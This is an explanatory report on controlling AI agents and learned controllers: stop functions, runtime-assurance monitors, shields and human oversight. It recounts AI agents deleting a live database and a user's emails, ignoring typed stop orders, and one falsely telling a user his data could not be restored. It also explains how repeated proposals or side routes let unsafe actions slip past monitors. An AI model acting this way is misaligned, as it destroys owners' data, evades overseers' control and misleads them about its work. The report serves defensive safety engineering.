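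Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that users could create tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway didn't make this choice obvious when they created one. The limits he listed restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's addresses probably had to work in the live environment, so even a narrower one might have been able to delete the database.

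Railway already had a suitable safeguard, a 48-hour delay on deletions, but it applied only in the dashboard, the web page customers use. Deletions through the API were immediate. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API.

| Mechanism | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
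|---|---|
| Token restricted to web addresses | Prevents it, because Railway rejects the command |
| Token that expires after the address work | Prevents it, if the work was already finished |
| Allowlist | Prevents it only if the agent can't run general commands |
| Cap on the number of deletions | None, as one command was enough |
| Separate test and live systems | Prevents it only if no live token is within the agent's reach |
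| Second approval | Prevents it, if the approver sees that the database is live |
| 48-hour delay | Lets Crane cancel the deletion |
| Backup that PocketOS can restore itself | Shortens the outage |

The delay would have been the most dependable of these, because it didn't require PocketOS to foresee anything. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which would have left almost 48 hours to cancel it.

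Many news reports quoted the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interview with Crane by the software vendor ServiceNow, cautions that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened. Session logs are better evidence. An agent's advice about recovery can be just as unreliable. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's live database in 2025 and then wrongly told him it could not be restored.

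### Stopping an agent that is already running

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until told to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to tools such as email. Yue's inbox was so large that the program condensed the conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces the messages Yue sent from a phone to stop it, including "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept deleting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue had to terminate it from the computer it was running on.

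The model processed the typed messages as more text alongside its task and could fail to follow them, whereas ending the program took effect whatever the model wrote. Li and colleagues tested text instructions more systematically in May 2026 with ControlBench, a set of 900 high-risk tasks for agents. Each task includes a restriction or a control signal, such as an order to stop. OpenClaw agents running GPT-5.2 failed to yield in 63% of the tasks. Two sets of add-on safety skills lowered this rate only to 58% and 59%.

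Li and colleagues counted an agent as failing if it gave usable help with a forbidden request or if it carried on after a stop signal, so these figures don't show the chance that an agent will ignore a stop button. They also tested only one model, now an older one, on tasks built from hostile prompts of the kind people use to get round a model's safety training. ControlBench suggests that added safety skills gave little control over this model, but it doesn't measure stops that act on the program or its credentials.

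### What a stop should cut

A stop function can act on the model, its credentials or its physical output, and each choice leaves something running:

- Ending the model's process prevents new decisions, but commands that it has already sent will still run, and a scheduled job may start another copy.
- Revoking credentials blocks every copy that uses them, though some services accept a token until it expires.
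- Cutting the output, such as a payment connection or a motor's power supply, works whatever the software does, but it can leave a machine or a patient in danger.

For an agent that handles payments, it makes sense to block its output first, then revoke its credentials, and finally end the process. In the opposite order, queued payments could go out while staff are still shutting down the model.

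A stop can also interrupt an action halfway. For example, it might arrive after an agent has taken $500 out of one account but before the money has reached another. Databases avoid this with transactions, which make all of a group of changes or none. A task that spans several companies can't usually be a single transaction, so designers need to prepare a reversal for each step, such as cancelling the hotel if the flight booking fails. Fixed code or a person should carry out the reversal, because the agent itself may have failed.

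People on duty need to be able to trigger the stop from wherever they are. Yue had the authority to stop the agent, but the only control that worked was on a computer elsewhere. A button on the phone that revoked the agent's access to the inbox would have been quicker. Guda and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have real authority to halt them. The agent must not have permission to disable the stop or to restart after it.

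Testers should trigger the stop at random moments in a copy of the system, including halfway through an action, and measure the time until the last command takes effect. They should also check that no other instance is still running and that the records agree. The tests are worth repeating whenever the model, its tools or its credentials change, because a new tool may open a route that the old stop doesn't block. Even 300 successful tests in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

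### When a person is too slow

The agent that Fadilpašić described deleted nearly 480 files a second. If its owner had needed 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the agent would have deleted about 14,000 files. An automatic trigger could revoke the agent's token after 50 deletions in ten seconds. The agent would have reached that threshold in about a tenth of a second, and if the revocation took another second, it would have deleted about 530 files in total.

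An automatic trigger like this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, such as clearing out old logs. The owner can raise the threshold for that job beforehand, as long as the agent can't raise it too.

Even an automatic trigger that counts deletions would not have helped PocketOS, because one command did all the damage. When a single action can cause serious harm, the check has to come before the action. The Therac-25 needed an interlock for the same reason, and a robot's protective stop has to act before the arm reaches a person.

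### Whether limits make agents useless

Companies use agents to handle situations that nobody planned for, and an agent limited to five commands is not much better than an ordinary script. Every approval also takes up someone's time. But Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that limits can also make an agent more useful. In their simulation of an airline's customer service, the tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

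Reddy and colleagues added four fixed gates that compared each proposed change with the airline's records. When a gate rejected a change, the agent received the reason and could try something else. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second, larger set of runs showed almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

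Almost all the gain with the older model came from the gate that checked cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so a company that added gates without auditing them could easily make its agent worse. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, gates added little. The gates also let a change through if they crashed. That avoids false blocks in an experiment, but a gate that protects patients or large payments should block the action when it fails.

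Another answer is to give the agent more freedom where mistakes do little harm. Prisma recommends giving the agent a throwaway database for each task, where it may delete anything, and requiring human confirmation for destructive commands everywhere else. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them irreversible, and each approval takes two minutes. Approving every action would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day, while approving only the irreversible ones would take ten minutes.

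The objection is stronger for an agent whose whole job is irreversible actions, such as trading shares or paying suppliers. Having a person approve every payment would defeat the purpose, so the owner has to rely mainly on caps, set at a loss the business can survive. Some opportunities will be lost, which security agencies from the US and four other countries accept in guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish).

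People may also be tempted to bypass limits that are too tight or awkward. A developer whose agent keeps failing for lack of permission may give it a token for the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token at Railway gave it more access than the work required. A service can make such workarounds less tempting by issuing the narrowest token by default and requiring people to request broader access.

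## Monitors with a safe fallback

When a payment service rejects a refund, the money stays where it was. But if software rejects a steering command for a moving machine and supplies no other, the machine carries on in the same direction, so another controller has to take over while it can still help.

In a design called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller during operation and switches to a fallback when needed. Insulin pumps that return to a preset rate and chemical plants with a separate shutdown system use the same idea. The best-known general form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

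### How Simplex works

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine most of the time, and nobody has to trust it. A safe controller can do less, perhaps only brake the machine to a halt, but engineers understand it well enough to rely on it. A monitor reads the machine's state and selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

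The difficult part is the switching rule. The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still succeed, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose a cart is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2 × braking) = 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres

At a steady speed, the cart covers the first 6 metres in 1.5 seconds, and it must start braking by then to stop before the wall. An alarm one metre from the wall would come 0.75 seconds too late.

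A real monitor must switch slightly earlier, because it checks the cart only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the AI can speed the cart up by 2 metres per second every second. At one check the cart is 4.5 metres from the wall. The brakes could still stop it, so a monitor that checks only whether the cart can stop now leaves the AI in charge. If the AI then accelerates, the cart is 4.09 metres from the wall at the next check, moving at 4.2 metres per second, and needs 4.41 metres to stop. Even with the brakes on from then, it hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second.

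The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the AI could give before the next check. At 4 metres per second, it must switch to the fallback at any distance below 4.82 metres. Checking a hundred times a second would reduce this threshold to 4.08 metres.

The calculation still depends on how well the brakes work. If oil on the track cuts their effect by a quarter, the cart needs 5.33 metres to stop, and it will hit the wall even though the monitor switched when it was designed to. Engineers have to base the calculation on the weakest braking they expect, so in normal conditions the cart stops earlier than it needs to.

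### Shielding

Sometimes it is enough to block the AI's unsafe actions and otherwise leave it in control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield that does this in one of two ways. It either gives the AI a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the AI's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second method also works with a model that has finished training, because the model doesn't have to be trained with the shield.

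Suppose the cart is again 4.5 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, and the AI can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Accelerating leads to the crash described above. Holding speed leaves 4.1 metres at the next check, just over the 4 metres needed to stop. The shield blocks acceleration and lets the AI choose between the other two, whereas the Simplex monitor would already have switched to the brakes. At 4.1 metres the shield also blocks holding speed, so the AI must brake.

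A shield has to plan further ahead when actions have lasting effects. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres can flow in before an opened valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. When the water is low, the shield opens the valve in time to keep the tank from running dry.

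Software can calculate such limits in advance by treating the problem as a game between two players. One picks the valve settings, and the other picks the worst flows that the designers' model of the tank permits. The shield allows only moves that leave the first player able to keep the tank from ever overflowing or running empty. Even this small example produced a game with 602 states. The model can be crude, but it has to include everything the real tank might do. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and make the tank overflow.

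### Control barrier functions

A shield suits a short list of actions, but a motor can accept any acceleration within its range. For such machines, engineers often use a control barrier function, written h, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the machine can stay safe and zero at the edge. A filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 6 metres may shrink by up to 6 metres per second, a margin of 2 metres by up to 2, and a margin of zero not at all.

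For the cart, a suitable margin is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/4, where d is the distance to the wall. If a is the acceleration towards the wall, the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/2). With α = 1, the condition becomes

a ≤ 2(h/v − 1)

At 4 metres per second, the filter would treat the AI's commands as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | What the filter permits |
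|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | Acceleration of up to 1 m/s² |
| 8 m | 4 m | Holding speed, but no acceleration |
| 6 m | 2 m | Only braking of at least 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 m | Only full braking, 2 m/s² |

When the AI's command breaks the condition, the filter usually substitutes the closest command that meets it. The cart slows gradually, whereas Simplex would brake hard at the last moment. A larger α lets the filter intervene later and more harshly. At α = 4, the AI could hold 4 metres per second until the cart was 5 metres from the wall. The formula assumes continuous checking, so a filter that runs ten times a second also needs some extra distance.

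The margin h must account for how hard the cart can brake. If h is simply the distance to the wall and α = 1, the speed limit is 4 metres per second at 4 metres, 3 at 3 metres and so on. A cart moving at that limit 4 metres from the wall would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared to stay within it, which is twice what its brakes can manage, so the filter would have no valid command to issue.

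### Why the owner can replace the AI

All three calculations use the cart's position, speed and brakes, not the AI's parameters or training. The safety argument therefore depends on the monitor and the fallback, so the owner can retrain or replace the AI without redoing it. This helps because a supplier may release a new model every few months, and a thorough safety assessment can take longer.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which a monitor with a safe fallback limits the risk of an accident. They count an action as acceptable only if the fallback can still rescue the system afterwards. Under their conditions, the chance of an accident over a whole run has an upper limit made up of two parts: the chance that the monitor ever approves an unacceptable action, and the chance that the safety argument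 for the fallback is wrong. This limit stays the same whatever the AI does, even if someone replaces it with a hostile one halfway through the run. A bad AI triggers the fallback more often, so the owner gets less work out of the system.

The proof assumes that the acceptable actions are known and that the fallback works. Wan and colleagues don't explain how to establish either, and for a walking robot or a chemical reactor those may be the hardest parts of the project. Their result also covers only systems with a single gate, so a machine with separate monitors on several channels would need further analysis.

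### When the AI keeps trying

A common way to build a monitor breaks the promise. Suppose the monitor tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves an unsafe one 5% of the time. After a rejection, the AI proposes something else. If every proposal is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 after 10 tries

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92 after 50 tries

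This can happen even when the AI isn't hostile, because developers often build agents to revise a plan after a rejection, or to generate many plans and use the best one that passes. Reddy and colleagues' airline agent, for example, received the reason for each rejection and could then try again.

Wan and colleagues are careful to treat independence as an assumption. If the monitor makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none, the chance of at least one mistake stays at 5% however often the AI tries. If a mistake on one proposal rules out a mistake on any other, the chance reaches 50% after 10 tries and certainty after 20. An owner who doesn't know how the mistakes are related can't rely on the 5% figure once the AI is allowed to retry.

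Wan and colleagues propose to fix this by certifying the whole set of admissible actions at once. The 5% must then be the chance that the set contains any unsafe action, and the AI gains nothing from repeated attempts because it can only pick from the set. Suppose the cart's distance sensor is accurate to within 0.3 metres. The monitor subtracts 0.3 metres from the reading and calculates the highest safe acceleration. The same limit applies to every proposal, so an unsafe one can pass only if the sensor is wrong by more than 0.3 metres. Wan and colleagues recommend a fixed calculation of this kind, which leaves measurement as the only source of statistical error.

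Even a certified set carries some risk at every check, and the risks add up. At ten checks a second, an eight-hour shift contains 288,000 checks. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe set, the chance of at least one unsafe set during the shift is at most about 29%. A guarantee that the sensor's error stays within bounds for the entire shift is therefore much more useful than a separate guarantee for each reading.

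The repair also fails if the AI can reach the motors by another route, such as a spare cable or, less obviously, a rule that skips the check when the AI reports high confidence. A faulty AI may be very confident. If an agent uses software tools, every tool that can produce a restricted effect has to pass through the monitor. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which three tools produced such an effect without passing the relevant check.

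### States that look the same

Some monitors can't distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. Suppose a dark shape across the cart's track could be either a shadow, which the cart can safely cross, or a steel box, which it can't. If both produce exactly the same sensor readings, the monitor must let the cart continue equally often in both cases. If it lets the cart cross 90% of shadows, it will also let it drive into 90% of boxes.

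Wan and colleagues prove a general version:

chance of approving the unsafe action + chance of refusing the safe one + difference between the readings ≥ 1

The difference is 0 when the readings are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the difference is 0.3 and the owner accepts a 1% chance of approving the unsafe action, the monitor must stop the cart for at least 69% of harmless shadows. A better algorithm can't lower this percentage, because the limit comes from the information in the readings.

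The system can still be safe without determining whether the shape is a shadow or a box. The owner could fence the track to keep boxes out. The monitor could permit only actions that are safe in both cases, such as creeping forward slowly enough to stop before the shape. If no action is safe in both, the fallback has to take over. The owner could also buy a sensor that responds to steel, but taking more readings with the old one won't help if it gives the same readings for shadows and boxes.

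### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex twice on real machines, using lightweight neural networks. Both times, the AI and the safety software shared a chip, and a program called a hypervisor kept them separate so a crash or an intruder on the AI's side couldn't affect the safety software.

One machine was a pendulum that a motor balanced upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The monitor combined the angles and speeds into one number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple controller could recover. At 1 the monitor switched to the simple controller, and it returned control to the neural network only when the number had fallen to 0.1, so that the two wouldn't alternate rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling, and the simple controller took over and steadied it.

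The motor needed a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 exchanges with the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds. A slower exchange would not necessarily have been dangerous, because the monitor also checked for late responses. To save time, Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead that the cart needed at 4.5 metres. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious enough to make up for this. The omission never caused a failure in their tests, but they advise designers to consider it.

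The other machine was a small rover that drove down a 20-metre corridor. It measured distances by lidar, which times reflected laser light. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed where necessary, and the rover finished the course.

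These are good demonstrations of the switching, but they don't measure how often it would fail over years of use. The rover's network and monitor also relied on the same lidar, so both might miss a glass door that the lidar couldn't detect. The researchers made the protective zones at the sides smaller than the one in front, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide.

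### A less cautious fallback

False stops are the main practical complaint about Simplex. A self-driving car that brakes for every object near the road would avoid many collisions but be almost useless. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the braking by letting the safety layer use some of the AI's output. Their safety layer finds obstacles with a geometric lidar method, which engineers have proved will detect any obstacle above a minimum height that depends on its distance. The AI locates the lane markings, so if an obstacle is in the next lane, the car eases off the accelerator instead of braking.

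The researchers made the AI miss an obstacle in a driving simulator and ran each design ten times:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier Simplex design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither safety design completed the route, because the test ended when the car stopped. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the safety layer send the obstacle's position to the AI, so that the AI could plan a path round it. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs.

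Safety engineers normally don't let a safety layer use unverified AI output. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for outputs, such as lane detection, that neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. They prove that the earlier design's guarantee still holds as long as the lane detection is correct. If the AI gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, their design can be riskier than the earlier one. This may not be rare, because one neural network in the car they tested produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so heavy rain could spoil both at once. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

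### Safe driving to the wrong place

A monitor checks only the conditions that someone has written down. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty orders, such as skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or taking a route without enough fuel to finish it. A Simplex monitor designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor.

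Tsai and Hariri then added the mission's rules to the monitor and had it predict several steps ahead. The success rate rose to 73%. With only one step of prediction it was 52%, because the car often couldn't recover by the time the monitor detected the problem.

In all 30 missions that still failed, the fallback had activated but wasn't good enough, so better detection would have achieved little without a better fallback. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which doesn't get a car back to a missed checkpoint through dense traffic. In 24 of these missions the car also broke a basic driving-safety limit, so a Simplex designer shouldn't have trusted this fallback.

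### Payments

Some financial risks fit the method well. Suppose a firm's agent pays bills from an account that must keep $20,000 for Friday's wages. The safety margin is the balance minus $20,000, and a monitor can calculate it exactly before each payment. Commitments also matter, just as the cart's speed matters as well as its distance. If a contract costs $8,000 a month and requires three months' notice, the firm still owes $24,000 after it gives notice, and that amount is the contract's "stopping distance".

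The monitor has to track all agents' spending together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and act independently. If $60,000 has been spent and each agent separately finds enough left for a $30,000 payment, both payments go through and the total reaches $120,000. A single gate that processes requests one at a time would reject the second payment.

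Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to a simulated shopping agent in *From Refusal to Recovery*. The cart had to be under $50 at checkout, and the agent could remove at most five items before then. Refusing to act would have left an over-budget cart over budget. The researchers trained a small language model to choose removals by their effect on the final total. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, also succeeded from seven without any special training, so this test gives little evidence about whether the method is needed for shopping.

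Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor and a recovery policy for a simulated car. The recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, but the monitor recognised only 56% of the actions after which recovery failed. Simplex is attractive because its monitor is simple enough to verify, and this monitor lacked that advantage because it was a learned model. The training also needed a simulator that shows the consequences of each action, and a supplier's reaction to a late payment is harder to simulate than a budget.

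Even an exact budget check only prevents overspending. The agent could stay within budget and still pay $900 to the wrong supplier. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) draws a similar distinction between keeping a system inside a safe region, the usual task of runtime assurance, and deciding whether to release a particular high-risk action. For the second task, a monitor would need independent evidence, such as a matching invoice.

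### Prescriptions

Parts of prescribing have formulas too. A monitor can compare a dose with the maximum for the patient's weight, or a drug with the patient's allergies. Whether the patient needs the drug is a judgement on which doctors may disagree.

The larger difficulty is that the software has so little information about the patient. The acne drug isotretinoin, for example, may suit one patient but not another who is pregnant and doesn't know it. If both type "not pregnant" into an app, the software can't tell them apart, as with the shadow and the steel box. Software that approves the drug for 90% of the patients it would suit will also approve it for 90% of pregnant patients who give the same answers. One solution is to exclude the drug, as Utah's acne pilot does. Another is a pregnancy test, which gives the monitor a reading that differs between the two patients.

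A prescribing monitor also needs a fallback, but declining to prescribe a medicine that is dangerous to stop is safe only for a while. An engineer can calculate when a cart must start braking, but how long a patient can safely wait for a prescription depends on the drug, the illness and how many tablets the patient has left, and the software may not have that information.

### Judgement by several models

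Where nobody can write a formula, developers may use other AI models to judge each action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for agents that manage cloud computing systems. In one example, an agent short of disk space deletes a folder called "active" because it reads the name as meaning backups in progress, but the folder holds the only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission, so a fixed rule could easily let it through.

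He and Yu send each proposed action to a panel of models from different families and with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The models can read the evidence but can't change anything, and a separate gate carries out the action only if enough of them approve. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. The panel typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds, which is acceptable for a database change but far too slow for a robot arm.

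That is a large improvement, but not a guarantee like the one the cart's monitor gives. The safety figures leave out the scenarios that He and Yu classed as ambiguous, where a panel would be most useful. Retries are also a problem again. If the 0.3% applied independently to each attempt, an agent that made 100 unsafe proposals would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one through. A limit of three attempts would keep the chance below 1% even in the worst case, where the panel never wrongly approves more than one of the three, as long as the agent couldn't reset the count by rewording its request.

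Researchers who adapt the design for less physical tasks tend to acknowledge this gap. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models' advice to industrial plants, keeps an independent checker separate from the untrusted proposer but disclaims the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make Simplex the runtime layer of a research programme for vehicles and robots, and they list writing specifications among the unsolved problems even for these physical systems.

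For payments and prescriptions, it is sensible to combine fixed checks with a panel of models. The fixed checks can enforce budgets, maximum doses and lists of permitted drugs. The panel can look for mistakes the rules don't cover, and can block an action but never override a fixed check. If the models disagree or evidence is missing, the system should hold the action and pass it to a person early enough for them to decide before the delay does harm.

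## Human oversight and taking over control

Human oversight means that people monitor a system and have the information, time and power to intervene. In practice, overseers often lack at least one of these. For example, when software holds a payment for a person to review, the reviewer may have thirty seconds to decide and forty more payments waiting.

### Before, during and after the action

People can approve each action beforehand, watch the software work and step in, or review afterwards what it did. These forms of oversight make different demands:

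| Form | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The proposed action, and facts from a source other than the software | Enough to check before the delay does harm | Judging single cases | The action can't go ahead without consent |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Live readings that stay accurate when the software is wrong | Enough to notice, decide and act before the harm | Running the process without the software | A working stop and a safe state to stop in |
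| Review afterwards | Full records, including results | Harm slow or reversible enough to wait for the review | Spotting patterns across many cases | Power to reverse actions and withdraw the software |

Prior approval is the only form of human oversight that can prevent harm from a single irreversible action, such as a large payment to the wrong company. Monitoring suits continuous processes like distillation, where problems usually develop over minutes or hours. Review afterwards is enough when someone can still undo the damage, which is why Utah's acne pilot can move from prior approval to weekly or monthly checks.

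De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for agents in banks, from human review of every output to audits after the fact. A person has to formally approve any move to a higher level, but a violation can lead to an immediate downgrade. This asymmetry is sensible, because an unnecessary downgrade wastes some staff time, while an undeserved upgrade could cost customers their savings. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a working bank.

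*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) ties the form of oversight to risk. In its scheme, AI may handle data entry alone, people must supervise content moderation, and people must make the final decision in high-risk work such as robotic surgery. The scheme fails when a risky decision can't wait for a person. An insulin pump may adjust its dose every five minutes overnight, so a patient who had to approve each change couldn't sleep.

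### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

The checking would occupy more than ten people for a full eight-hour shift. This supports the view of the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden that it is unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does.

Most firms would therefore send reviewers only a selection. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a filter escalates 200 actions, including eight of those ten. Reviewing them takes 100 minutes a day. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the dangerous actions will stop about seven. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only eight, because the other two never reach a person. The filter has become the main safeguard, so engineers should test it as thoroughly as a shutdown valve.

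A filter that relies on the agent's own confidence will miss its confident mistakes. Fixed triggers, such as a payment above a set amount or to a new recipient, are safer. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the actions that the filter let through, but this finds rare errors slowly. For example, if the filter lets through 9,800 actions a day, including two errors, and reviewers check 100 of them, they have about a 2% chance of seeing an error on a given day and about a 46% chance of seeing at least one over 30 days.

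How software hands over a case can also influence the reviewer's judgement. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 259 clinicians to an AI adviser that always gave a prediction or one that could abstain. Without AI, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Inaccurate predictions lowered that figure significantly, and letting the AI abstain reduced this effect overall. However, when it abstained, clinicians were more likely to undertreat patients who needed help.

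Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Undertreatment increased only among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. A firm that escalates cases should therefore test the wording of the notice as well as the filter, and teach new reviewers what an escalation means.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats developed the idea of "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. They wanted more than a person's presence in the loop, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for such control, based on philosophers' accounts of when people are responsible for their actions.

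The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

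The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do. That same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. Suppose a hospital treats only adults, and its software sets their doses correctly based on weight, kidney function and other medicines. The software's engineers know it was designed only for adults, but they assume the doctors are responsible for the doses. The doctors accept that responsibility but believe the software works for any patient. Nobody both knows the software's limits and feels responsible for the doses, so if the hospital opens a children's ward, the software might set the children's doses without anyone intervening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a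 similar gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

A system can also satisfy tracing but fail tracking. This happens when a factory's camera model rejects parts because of a shadow instead of cracks, but the engineer in charge understands that the model can make such mistakes and accepts responsibility for using it.

Tracing can identify someone to blame after an accident, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. They argue that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. Before relying on the dosing software, for example, a doctor could ask which patients it was designed for and how to override it.

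The two conditions leave a lot unspecified, including whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. A system can meet both and still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition. The conditions also include no time limit. A trading agent could follow the reasons of an owner who understands it well and still lose the owner's money before the owner could react to a faulty price feed.

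### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave a person the rare cases that were too hard to automate. That person must also take over when the automation fails, but gets out of practice while it works. Better automation can make the problem worse, because failures become rarer and the operator is less prepared for them.

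An operator who used to adjust the valves on a distillation column 20 times a shift, or thousands of times a year, might adjust them only twice a year after AI takes over. Most of the earlier adjustments were easy, but the operator now makes only the hard ones, when something unusual has happened.

The argument depends on the claims that people rely too much on automation that is usually right, and that their own performance declines when they use it regularly. Some of the best recent evidence on both claims comes from medicine.

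### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

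The same radiologists rated both kinds of case, so differences between them can't explain the drop. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, and hospitals probably wouldn't keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. The result shows how strongly a suggestion can sway an expert, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in clinical practice.

Newer studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI generally improved performance but also led to a 7% rate of automation bias, measured as cases where wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make their consequences worse.

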